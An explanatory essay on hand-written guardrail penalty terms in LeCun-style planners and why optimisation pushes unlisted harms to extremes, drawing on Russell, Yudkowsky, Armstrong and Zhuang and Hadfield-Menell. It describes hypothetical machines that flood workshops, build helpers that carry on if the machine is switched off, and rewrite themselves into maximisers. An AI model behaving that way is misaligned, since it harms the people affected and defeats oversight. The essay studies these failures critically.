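# Hand-written penalty terms for harms and the planners that optimise against them

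## What is a guardrail cost term, and how does a planner use it?

A planner is a machine that chooses actions by searching. It predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of actions, scores each outcome with a number called a cost, and carries out the sequence with the lowest total cost. Control engineers have used predictive models this way since the 1950s and call the method model-predictive control.

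The planner chooses a sequence of actions by its cost alone, so the cost has to include everything the designers care about. One part, the task cost, measures how far a predicted outcome falls short of the assigned goal. The rest is made up of guardrail terms, which are penalties the designers add, one for each harm they have thought of. These make a plan that would injure somebody or break something score worse than one that would not.

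The best-known advocate of building AI this way is Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and has since defended it against people who think giving machines goals is itself the danger. A different doubt is that people write a limited number of guardrail terms in advance, while the number of plans a machine can find grows as its search improves. Whether the list can stay adequate depends a good deal on exactly how a planner uses it.

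### The planning loop

Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the table after dinner. LeCun often uses this task himself. In *World Models* (2026), the slides of a lecture he gave at Brown University in April 2026, he remarks that any ten-year-old can do it without practice and that current robots come nowhere close. A robot built to his 2022 design would go through these steps:

1. A perception module turns the camera images into an estimate of the current state of the world, written s[0]: plates here, glasses there, a person in the doorway.
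2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model, which is a learned component, predicts where the sequence would lead. It takes the current state and the first action and returns the next state, then takes that state and the second action, and so on: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number and adds the numbers up over the whole sequence.
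5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total, and the loop returns to the prediction step until the search settles on a minimum.

The robot then carries out the first action, or the first few, looks at the table again and makes a new plan. This lets it revise a plan that has started to go wrong.

The robot can reject many bad plans this way without touching a plate. LeCun does not prescribe a search method. If small changes in the actions produce small changes in the cost, the planner can use the gradient to find the adjustment that lowers the cost fastest. If the cost changes abruptly, the planner needs another method, such as dynamic programming or the tree search used in chess programs.

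With the guardrail terms written separately from the task, the quantity that the planner minimises is:

total cost = task cost + Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(sₜ)

Here gᵢ(sₜ) is the penalty for harm i in the state predicted for time t, and it is zero when that harm is absent. The weight wᵢ sets how much the harm counts relative to completing the task. The sums run over all predicted states and all harms on the list.

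Suppose the robot's task cost is the number of minutes it takes to clear the table, and each listed harm, such as breaking a glass, adds 100 when it happens. The planner has found two plans. In plan A, the robot makes several careful trips, which take 8 minutes and harm nothing, so the cost is 8. In plan B, it carries everything out in one pile in 3 minutes, but the world model predicts that a glass will break, so the cost is 103. The planner therefore chooses A, whereas without the guardrail it would have chosen B at a cost of 3. The designers did not have to tell the robot how many trips to make or how high it may stack.

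The world model's prediction of whether the glass will break may be uncertain. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of an earlier lecture at Harvard, LeCun has the model produce a range of plausible outcomes and notes that the planner can then plan for the average case or the worst case. This choice can change which plan the planner picks. For example, a neater version of plan B might still take 3 minutes but break a glass only one time in twenty-five. Its average cost would be 3 + 0.04 × 100 = 7, which is lower than plan A's cost, but its worst-case cost would be 103, which is higher.

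### LeCun's proposal

In the 2022 paper, the cost of a state is C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, IC(s). The critic, TC(s), is trained to predict future intrinsic cost, so that the machine does not have to simulate everything far ahead. Both are weighted sums of simpler terms. For the intrinsic cost, the sum is IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s), and each term supplies one behavioural drive.

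Guardrails belong to the intrinsic cost. LeCun requires this part to be immutable, closed both to learning and to outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But another module, the configurator, adjusts its weights to suit the task. LeCun acknowledges that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the machine's basic drives hard to control, and he mentions in passing that these drives include the terms that implement safety guardrails.

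By the time of the Harvard lecture, the diagrams showed the guardrails as a separate box. LeCun defines the task objective as a measure of divergence from the goal, and guardrail objectives as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety". He applies the task cost to the final state and the guardrail costs to the entire trajectory. Suppose a kitchen robot plans to sweep a carving knife past somebody's face and then lay it in the sink. The final state is fine, so only a penalty on the states along the way would count against the plan.

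The Brown slides, like the Harvard slides, extend this arrangement to planning at several levels of detail. LeCun's example is a journey from his office at New York University to Paris. The upper level of the planner uses coarse, long-range predictions to find a way to reduce the distance to Paris. The first step of its plan, getting to the airport, becomes the goal of the level below, which works out that the traveller should go down to the street and take a taxi. Guardrail costs are needed at both levels because the upper level leaves out detail in order to plan further ahead. A plan described as "go to the airport" contains no pedestrians, so a penalty for hitting one can only act at the lower level, where the predictions include the street. A harm that takes weeks to develop, however, would not appear in predictions that cover only a few seconds. Designers therefore have to decide at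 which level each harm would show up, and perhaps write several versions of the same term.

LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The guardrails in the design are less advanced than the planning. DINO-WM, one of the robot-planning systems in the Brown slides, plans with a world model built on learned image features, and the only cost in its diagram is the distance between the predicted state and the target state. Such a demonstration is evidence that planning with a learned model can work, but it gives no evidence about guardrails.

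### Why the guardrails are supposed to bind

LeCun gave his fullest recent defence of the idea in February 2026, in an argument with Yoshua Bengio. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio had proposed that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals might give them dangerous drives. LeCun replied, in a post reproduced by the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), that he does not believe a system without an objective can do anything useful. He agrees with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason: they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He proposes building systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", with safety guardrails among those goals, so that the machine must abide by the guardrails "by construction".

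A planner computes the guardrail terms afresh for every plan it considers, even in situations nobody foresaw. Fine-tuning a language model on examples of good conduct, by contrast, gives it a tendency to behave well in situations resembling the examples. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun objects that such training covers the common questions but always leaves a long tail of others, on which a model that seemed clever can produce nonsense.

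The terms also penalise outcomes rather than particular actions. LeCun argued in 2022 that an objective is easier to engineer than a complete behaviour. He also argued that it is more robust, because unexpected conditions can invalidate a prescribed behaviour, whereas a planner can look for another way to satisfy the objective. Similarly, a single penalty on broken glass covers stacking glasses too high, walking too fast, leaving a glass on the edge of the counter, and other ways to break a glass that the designers never imagined. Because one term can rule out an unlimited number of plans, the number of possible plans does not by itself show that a finite list of terms will fail. An argument that it will fail has to show that there are more kinds of harm than the list can cover.

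If the world model predicts a harm and the corresponding term registers it, the cost of the plan goes up by the amount the designers set. Whether the planner avoids the harm still depends on whether that increase is larger than the amount by which the plan lowers other costs. LeCun's wording moves between penalties and strict constraints. His diagrams show guardrail costs, but in the text of the Brown slides the machine accomplishes its task "subject to safety guardrails", which is how a mathematician would introduce a condition that no solution may violate. Under a strict constraint, the planner would reject plan B instead of adding 100 to its cost. This can matter a great deal for a listed harm, but it makes no difference for a harm with no term, because neither a penalty nor a constraint covers it.

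The 2022 design also lets the machine act without the planner. Planning is slow, so LeCun has the machine train a faster reactive policy to imitate the planner's results, much as a person stops thinking about a practised skill. The policy goes straight from the perceived state to an action without using the world model or the cost, so no guardrail term checks the action when it is chosen. The action's safety depends on how accurately the policy imitates the planner. In this respect the machine seems closer to a fine-tuned language model, whose safety also comes from training. A cautious designer could keep risky tasks under the planner, but the machine would then perform them more slowly.

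The construction guarantees that the planner follows the written cost. People still have to write that cost, and LeCun does not claim that the construction supplies the right guardrails. He expects machines to have a form of morality one day and, as The Decoder reported from his debate with Adam Brown, thinks its alignment will depend on how humans define the goals and guardrails.

### Which guardrails has he named?

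LeCun gave some of the most concrete examples of guardrails in a LinkedIn post in August 2025. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts towards people. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own long-standing proposal to "hardwire the architecture" so that a system can only act towards the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails, as quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports his examples. Two of them, subservience to humans and empathy, are very general. The others are simple rules against running people over and against swinging an arm around when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun says there would be many such low-level rules, and compares them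 to the instincts of animals.

The 2022 paper offers further candidates for the intrinsic cost, though many of them protect the robot. LeCun suggests terms for excessive force on its body, dangerous electrical, chemical or thermal surroundings, high power consumption and a low battery. He also suggests social drives, such as seeking human company, enjoying praise and finding people's pain unpleasant, and a high cost when the machine is wielding dangerous tools. This last term would presumably have to be relaxed for a robot clearing the table to carry the knives. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published a few months before the paper, gives damage to the agent and "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as examples of immediate discomfort, but does not specify the constraints.

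There is little detail beyond this. The diagrams in the Harvard and Brown slides have boxes labelled "Guardrail" but don't specify any harms. The 2022 paper ends with a list of open problems that includes how to train the world model on video, how to search for good actions, and how the configurator finds subgoals, but not how to choose guardrail terms.

Some of the examples are also closer to being usable than others. An engineer can picture writing a penalty for running people over, which needs a function that takes a predicted state and returns a large number if the vehicle and a person occupy the same place. Empathy would need a function that finds human suffering in a predicted state, which is a set of numbers in a representation that the machine has learned for itself. That representation also leaves things out, because LeCun wants world models to drop details that are irrelevant or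 unpredictable, and a guardrail term can penalise only what remains. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that the architecture may lead to machines that are controllable and kind, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem that centres on the intrinsic cost module.

The case for safety by construction depends on a good list of household dangers, which nobody has written yet. Such a list may still be possible. The proposal is an outline, and it would be odd to expect a complete list in a paper about machine learning.

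### Listed and unlisted harms

A harm is listed if some guardrail term penalises it. It is unlisted if people would object to it and no term does. The robot's designers have listed broken glass, but if they have not thought of wine on the carpet, it is an unlisted harm and adds nothing to the sum. A plan that spills the wine then has the same cost as a plan of the same length that does not.

When the planner picks the plan that spills, it is working as LeCun's construction requires, because that plan has the lowest total cost. A better search algorithm or a more accurate world model would not add the missing term. Even if the world model predicts the stain perfectly, the prediction does not change the total if the cost ignores stains. LeCun's complaint that training language models always leaves a long tail of cases might apply here in another form. The planner can handle situations that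 nobody foresaw, but it can only account for harms that somebody anticipated.

How much this matters depends on which plans the planner can find. A weak planner may compare only a few ordinary ways of clearing a table, most of which are harmless for reasons the designers never had to write down. A stronger planner can compare far more, since ten possible actions at each step give ten billion sequences of ten steps and a hundred billion billion sequences of twenty. If the stronger planner considers every plan the weaker one did and more, the lowest cost it finds is the same or lower. So, provided the predictions are right, more search never gives a worse result by the designers' written measure.

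However, the written measure omits the unlisted harms, and this arithmetic does not settle what happens to them. If the guardrail terms and their weights are fixed in advance, and the set of plans that the planner can find and compare grows, would people still accept the unlisted harms of the plan with the lowest total cost?

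## Why does optimisation push unlisted things to extremes?

Leaving a harm out of a planner's objective can lead to worse outcomes than leaving that harm to chance. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

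### Splitting ten units of power

Suppose a household robot has 10 units of power to divide between cleaning a room and cooling it. Let x ≥ 0 be the power for cleaning and y ≥ 0 the power for cooling, with x + y ≤ 10. The designers set the task cost at 10 − x and forget about the temperature. The planner then chooses x = 10 and y = 0, and the room gets as hot as the weather can make it.

This cost does not penalise cooling, but cooling uses power that would lower the task cost if the robot spent it on cleaning. Even if the tenth unit of power removed only a single speck of dust, the planner would still take that unit away from cooling, because the cost includes dust but not temperature. The harm can therefore be far larger than the gain that caused it.

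A penalty for a different harm does not help. Say the designers add a penalty of 100 for scratching the floor. If the robot can avoid scratches by steering more carefully, it will, and the best split is still x = 10 and y = 0. If it could protect the floor only by cleaning less, the penalty might free some power, but nothing would direct it to cooling.

Russell wrote "often", and the example shows why this does not always happen. The robot pushes y to an extreme because the task and the cooling share a supply. If the cooling ran on a separate supply that the robot could not divert, changing y would not affect the robot's objective. An extreme value can also be harmless, since nobody would miss the cooling on a cold day. So the unlisted things at risk are mainly those that compete with the task for resources such as power, time, space or money. Stronger search may increase this competition.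 A weak planner might leave the cooling alone because its search never reaches a plan that reroutes the supply, whereas a stronger one might find such a plan.

### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the general pattern "edge instantiation". He describes it in *Edge instantiation*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia with many entries on AI alignment. He hypothesises that, for advanced systems, the best-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of the space of possible solutions, where people may see it as a very unnatural example of what they asked for, or no example at all. He claims that the problem is real and important and that most simple repairs will fail, but not that it is insoluble.

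One of Yudkowsky's examples starts from a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wiring the result as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough machine of this sort would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. A given amount of matter makes more faces if each face is smaller, so a machine that maximises the number of faces also minimises their size. This has the same structure as the power example, with matter as the shared supply and the size of each face as the variable the designers left out.

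Ambiguity allows such results, since the word "smile" covers drawings as well as people and "clean the room" doesn't mention the temperature. But ambiguity alone would produce a range of outcomes. A planner that minimises 10 − x leaves the room without cooling every time, whereas a robot that picked at random among the eleven ways of dividing all ten units in whole numbers would do so one time in eleven, and would give cooling 5 units on average.

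In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that a machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a smiley face from a human face. Hibbard is surely right that a machine could learn to tell them apart. However, a planner can represent a difference that has no effect on its objective. Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories*, on the site Read the Sequences, that if the training photographs contain no molecular smiley faces, they are equally consistent with a concept of "smile" that includes such faces and one that excludes them. He adds that even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would not rescue the proposal, because a weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. Hibbard's objection therefore weakens the smiley-face example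 more than the argument it illustrates.

### Plans the designers did not imagine

Designers might hope to catch such results in advance by imagining various plans and working out which has the lowest cost. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives a semi-formal account of how this check can fail. The article uses utility, a score that the machine maximises, but a cost works the same way with the sign reversed. Let C be the written cost and V the designers' own standard of what is good. Among the plans they consider, the designers find that p₁ has the lowest cost and that it is also good by their own standard, so they conclude that a planner minimising C would be a fine thing to build. The planner, however, searches a larger set of plans, which contains p₁ and also a plan p₀ that never occurred to them:

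C(p₀) < C(p₁), while V(p₀) is much lower than V(p₁)

The article describes a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the best goal for an AI would be to keep improving how far it can compress its sensory data. He expected this goal to motivate science and art. In the discussion afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the machine would do better at this goal by building devices that encrypt long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. Data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing, and the machine could repeat this indefinitely.

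People may miss plans like this because they search for plans they would like. This is a particular problem for a guardrail list, which designers write by imagining what might go wrong. They may also miss the gap in testing if the version under test searches too few plans to find p₀. Edge instantiation is the further claim that an unforeseen maximum, which could in principle be anywhere, will usually be somewhere strange and extreme, which gives designers a hint about where to look.

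### Is "good enough" safer?

If the room doesn't need to be perfectly clean, the designers can cap cleaning, x, at 6 units and set the task cost at 6 − x. The planner then chooses x = 6, and every value of y from 0 to 4 gives a total cost of zero. Cooling no longer competes with cleaning, so the optimisation no longer pushes cooling to an extreme. For a modest task in a familiar setting, this may be most of what the designers need.

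The planner still has to carry out one of the tied plans, and the cost does not determine which. Such ties are common. *Multiple optimal solutions*, a page in the documentation for Gurobi's optimisation software, explains that a handful of variables dominate the objective in many practical problems. For instance, the cost of a staffing plan typically depends on how many people work on a given day, not on who they are.

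The choice among tied solutions can depend on the algorithm. The simplex method always returns a corner of the set of allowed solutions, according to a reply in an IBM forum thread, *Interior point and dual simplex gave different results* (2019), with posts by Devin063. In the power example, that would mean y = 0 or y = 4. A barrier method, which approaches the solution through the interior, ends at the analytic centre of the tied solutions, according to Gurobi's *Determine the solution from the optimal facet in LP*. This would give y = 2 unless a further step moved the result to a corner. A software setting might therefore determine whether the people in the room are sweltering or comfortable.

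Any small extra term in the cost also breaks the tie. LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost include a term for high power consumption. If the designers added a penalty of even 0.001 per unit of power used, y = 0 would again be the only best value, so a term meant to save power would restore the full pressure against cooling.

The designers also have to be careful about what they cap. If they cap only the credit for cleaning, so that 10 units score the same as 6, then x = 10 and y = 0 is also one of the tied plans.

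### The cauldron

Yudkowsky's other main example comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Somebody tells a machine to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop. In the simplest version, the designers gave credit for the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets scored higher than 4. Suppose they had foreseen this and forbidden the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The machine stays within the limit but builds other machines, which build still more, and these flood the workshop. The limit rules out one extreme plan, but the highest-scoring plan that remains is extreme in a different way.

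A yes-or-no goal can still push a planner to extremes, because even though a full cauldron cannot become any fuller, the planner can make success more likely. Let the task cost be 0 if the cauldron is full and 1 if it is not. The expected cost of a plan is then 1 minus the probability that the cauldron ends up full. Pouring in four buckets and stopping might give a probability of 99.9%, for an expected cost of 0.001. Building extra machines to keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks down or somebody removes some water, might raise the probability to 99.99% and lower the expected cost to 0.0001. The planner therefore builds the extra machines, even though they cause a flood, because they reduce the expected cost by 0.0009.

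In a talk at Stanford University, which MIRI published as *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky finds two faults in this goal. It leaves out nearly everything else that people care about, such as whether the workshop floods or somebody dies. It also sets no limit on effort, because the probability of success can always go up slightly. The machine would therefore build helpers that would carry on if someone switched it off, even without being told to, because they raise that probability.

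Still, the yes-or-no goal helps. If a planner's world model makes a single prediction, and predicts a full cauldron under both plans, the two plans tie. The pressure towards extremes returns when the model represents uncertainty and the planner minimises average cost, which most engineers would regard as an improvement. Even then, the gain from flooding the workshop is only 0.0009, so a penalty of 0.001 for a wet floor would be enough to prevent it, whereas an open-ended goal might need a very large penalty. But if no term covers the wet floor, the planner will flood the workshop however small the gain.

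Designers could go further and replace the search for the best plan with a satisficer, which accepts any plan above some threshold, such as a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. Arbital's *Mild optimization* notes that this rule permits modest plans but does not exclude extreme ones, since a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes. The outcome then depends on how the system generates plans. If an earlier step ranks candidates by another measure, such as how little disk space they need, an extreme plan might rank first and then pass the threshold.

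Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, identifies another gap, which arises when machines can rewrite themselves. A maximiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, so a satisficer can often reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. A commenter gave the example of a satisficer that needs an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, but it gets 10 if it refuses them. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected total before the toss is only 8.5. If it first rewrites itself as a maximiser, it will refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises its expected total to the required 9.

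Other commenters objected that this depends on the definition of a satisficer. If the score stopped rising at 9 paperclips, the machine would gain nothing by changing. Armstrong answered that such a machine is already a maximiser, with an upper limit on its score, and the disagreement was largely about terminology. The argument has little relevance to a robot that can only move plates, but it seems more relevant to a planner that can write and run software.

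Some later designs aim at a target instead of a threshold. The agents in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* try to bring the expected value of some variable to a given number. With a target of 99.9%, a plan that reached 99.99% would miss it, so the machine would have no reason to sacrifice other things for extra certainty. Bounded goals can therefore remove the systematic push against unlisted things, but they do not protect those things. A plan could still reach exactly 99.9% and ruin the floor, just as fixing x at 6 leaves the cooling anywhere between 0 and 4.

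### What the argument assumes

Edge instantiation rests on two premises, both stated explicitly on Arbital. One is the orthogonality thesis, which claims that a highly capable machine could have almost any goal, so it has no built-in preference for what its designers meant. If this premise were false, a capable enough planner would realise that nobody wanted a flood and avoid causing one, so gaps in the list would matter much less.

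The premise holds almost by definition for LeCun's design, because a planner that overrode its written cost function after guessing what people meant would no longer be safe by construction. Designers could try to write a term for doing what people mean, but that seems at least as hard as writing one for empathy.

The other premise is that human values are too complex for a short formula to capture. If they were simple, designers could write them out in full, and the best-scoring plan would be what people wanted, however odd it looked. Arbital's article on unforeseen maxima compares looking for a simple formula to looking for a 1,000-byte program that roughly reproduces the text of *Hamlet*.

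This second premise may matter less for a machine with narrow powers, because its designers need to write down only the human values that its actions can affect. An engineer could plausibly list everything worth protecting within reach of a robot arm in a locked cage. The task becomes harder as the machine gains more ways to act, and a household robot can already affect a great deal.

### Possible ways out

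If both premises hold, Arbital lists three ways to avoid these extremes and says there may be others. One is full coverage, which means the cost includes everything people care about, so none of those variables is free to go to an extreme. The robot's cost would have to include the temperature as well as the dust, and a machine that protects people would have to count their freedom as well as their safety. The question for designers who write guardrail terms by hand is whether they can get close enough to full coverage by adding terms as faults appear.

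Limited optimisation means building a planner that reliably finds ordinary solutions without pushing anything to an extreme at any step. The difficulty with satisficers suggests that the planner's selection rule would have to make extreme plans unlikely, as the quantilizer, a planner that chooses at random among fairly good plans, is supposed to do. A low-impact planner would instead have a general penalty for changing the world, including in ways that nobody listed. Yudkowsky cautions that some solutions people would reject do not have a large impact in any ordinary sense. The penalty would also have to distinguish changes the task requires from other changes.

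Arbital also mentions searching only within a conservative boundary around approved plans, instead of everywhere outside a blacklist. All these approaches sacrifice some performance or require much more work. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much people lose when a single thing they care about goes to its extreme.

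## How much can one omitted harm cost?

A robot that ignores the temperature of a room can make the people in it miserable, but they can usually fix the problem by opening a window. Some writers on AI argue that leaving out a single thing can do far more harm, and in the worst case lead to the loss of nearly everything of value. If that were true of guardrail lists, a list that covered 99 out of 100 serious harms might protect people little better than no list.

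### Value fragility

Yudkowsky (2009) claims in *Value is Fragile* that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He has in mind a machine powerful enough to determine the whole future, and he asks the reader to imagine such machines with every human value except one.

One of these machines lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real, so it feels as if it is making a discovery or helping a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this last machine is possible. In another essay,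 *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value, although he calls drawing up such a list a fool's errand.

He says he would welcome a strange future, even a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and goals he could not understand. But he worries that a machine with a value missing would produce something dull, such as endless paperclips, because interesting things appear only when some goal system works to create them.

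The argument builds on the complexity of value, which is also a premise of edge instantiation. But complexity does not by itself make value fragile. An encyclopaedia is complex but would be almost as useful with one article missing, while even a simple telephone number is useless with one digit wrong. Yudkowsky also claims that human values, like the telephone number, can be ruined by one error in any of several places. "Not every single blow will shatter all value", he writes, but more than one possible blow would.

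Yudkowsky argues that a clever machine would not recover the missing value, boredom, for itself. Boredom presumably evolved because it was useful, which might suggest that any successful mind would have it. But he says the useful part is exploration, which means trying new options for as long as this is likely to be worthwhile. An efficient maximiser would explore that much and then repeat the best option it had found. On his account, the human taste for novelty for its own sake is an accident of how evolution built people.

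The essay mostly states a conclusion, and Yudkowsky says its full defence relies on about three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. His examples make it plausible that some omissions would be terrible if a machine had unlimited power, but they do not establish how common such omissions are or what happens when the machine's powers are modest.

The damage from omitting one harm also depends on how values combine. If the worth of a future is like a product of several factors, a zero in any of them makes the whole product zero, whereas in a sum it removes only one share. Consciousness looks like a factor in a product, because without it nobody enjoys anything else. Broken glasses and stained carpets look like items in a sum. Omitting an ordinary harm could still do unlimited damage, though, if that item can lower the sum without limit.

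### A model with attributes left out

The nearest formal counterpart to value fragility comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. A harm is a low value of some attribute, so a wine stain would be a low value of "cleanness of the carpet". The model has four other ingredients:

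- People's utility, U(s), is continuous and goes up whenever any attribute goes up.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and goes up with every attribute. This represents a shared limit on resources, so that past a certain point people can have more of one thing only by having less of another.
- Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
- The robot receives a proxy utility, Ũ, that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L. It changes the world gradually through feasible states and eventually brings Ũ as close as possible to its highest feasible value.

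The model does not specify how the robot searches. Apart from its success in raising the proxy, the robot is a black box.

Under Theorem 1, if the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in its J attributes, and the state settles at some point, then every omitted attribute ends at its floor. To see why, suppose the state settled with an omitted attribute still above its floor. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one of the proxy's attributes. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have settled there. The theorem therefore proves, under these assumptions, Russell's remark about unconstrained variables going to extreme values. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the resulting state is not necessarily bad, because the floors may be quite acceptable.

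Theorem 2 is about how bad things can get. Optimisation is "u-costly" if driving the proxy to its limit leaves people with utility of u or less. The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

(a) For every level u, the set of states that are feasible and worth at least u is compact.

(b) For every level u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every attribute k it omits, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the floor b_k is below B.

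If condition (a) holds, omitting any one attribute can make people arbitrarily badly off, provided that attribute can fall far enough.

A set of points like this is compact if it includes its boundary and does not run off to infinity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely explain the condition as meaning that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. The condition fails if, for example, people care about x + y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 10, because the feasible states worth at least 10 then form an endless line. A robot told to raise x can trade y for x one to one forever while utility stays at 10, so omitting y does no damage.

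The proof that (a) leads to (b) extends the argument for Theorem 1:

1. Choose any level of utility u, however low, and consider all the feasible states worth at least u. If there are none, the result is immediate. Otherwise, because the set is compact, one of these states has the highest proxy score. Call it s*.
2. Starting from s*, lower the omitted attribute k a little and use the freed resources to raise one of the proxy's attributes. This is possible only if k is not already at its floor, which is why the floor has to be low enough.
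3. The new state has a higher proxy score than s*, and therefore a higher score than every feasible state worth at least u.
4. A robot that drives the proxy to its limit will eventually pass the score of s* for good. From then on, every state it reaches is worth less than u.

Conversely, they show that if the set is not compact for some u, there is a proxy and a path along which the proxy rises as far as it can while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

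Ordinary diminishing returns can be enough to satisfy condition (a). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly how much utility people gain when a little more of the shared resource goes to that attribute. They prove that (a) holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, if U and C are both sums of separate functions of each attribute, and if the amount of resource needed for an extra unit of an attribute never drops below some positive amount. The robot's early trades between attributes may then raise utility, but if it keeps making them, they eventually lower it.

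### Four attributes and a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to a website's users. The designer's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four values may total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

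In the paper's plot, the outcome rises, levels off and then falls, which is easy to check by hand. The starting point and the figures in this table follow from the paper's formulas if the two proxy attributes rise together and the system always uses the whole budget. They do not appear in the paper itself.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
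| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, the site has plenty of diversity and well-being but makes hardly any money, so moving resources towards the proxy helps everyone. Utility reaches its maximum at (5, 5, 5, 5) and has fallen back to its starting value by (7, 7, 1, 1). In the last step, the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, 2 points in total, to gain about 0.14 on the proxy. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

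The overall loss, from 16 to 14.1, is still only about 12%. A site that started at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a utility of 12, would end up better off than it began. One omission, or even two, does little damage here because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Removing that floor would not change this, because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. The paper's assumption that every attribute always competes for resources holds in this example only above zero.

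The next example, which isn't in the paper either, uses a different budget to show the unlimited loss. There are two attributes, x and y, utility is x + y, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 2. The world starts at x = 0 and y = 0, which uses the whole budget. The robot's proxy is x alone. If the floor for y is −10, the robot pushes y down to −10, x rises to 0.9993, and utility is about −9. If the floor is −100, y goes to −100 and utility is about −99. With the lower floor, people lose another 90 points of utility and x rises by only another 0.0007. The robot still makes the trade because its proxy doesn't include y.

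So even when utility is a plain sum, one omission can lower it by any amount if the omitted thing can get bad enough. Value fragility in Yudkowsky's sense doesn't require anything to get that bad. If the website's four attributes were multiplied instead of added, the last row of the table would have zero utility, even with every floor at zero.

### Does this apply to guardrails?

Theorem 2 assumes that the proxy's score always rises with each attribute it includes. Guardrail terms violate this assumption, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover a planner that has them. For example, a penalty for breaking glasses is zero when no glass breaks, and the planner gains nothing by making the glasses safer still.

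However, the robot can cause the damage under weaker assumptions than the theorem's. In both proofs, it takes resources from an omitted attribute and uses them to raise a single attribute of the proxy. This only requires that one part of the objective always improves with more resources, and the task cost can be that part.

Suppose the robot that cleans and cools a room needs 2 of its 10 units of power to steer carefully and avoid the penalty for scratching the floor. If more cleaning always lowers its task cost, the best plan spends 8 units on cleaning, 2 on steering and none on cooling. As before, capping the task at 6 units of cleaning removes the incentive to take power from cooling. Spending the 2 leftover units on more cleaning would not lower the task cost, so the proof does not apply.

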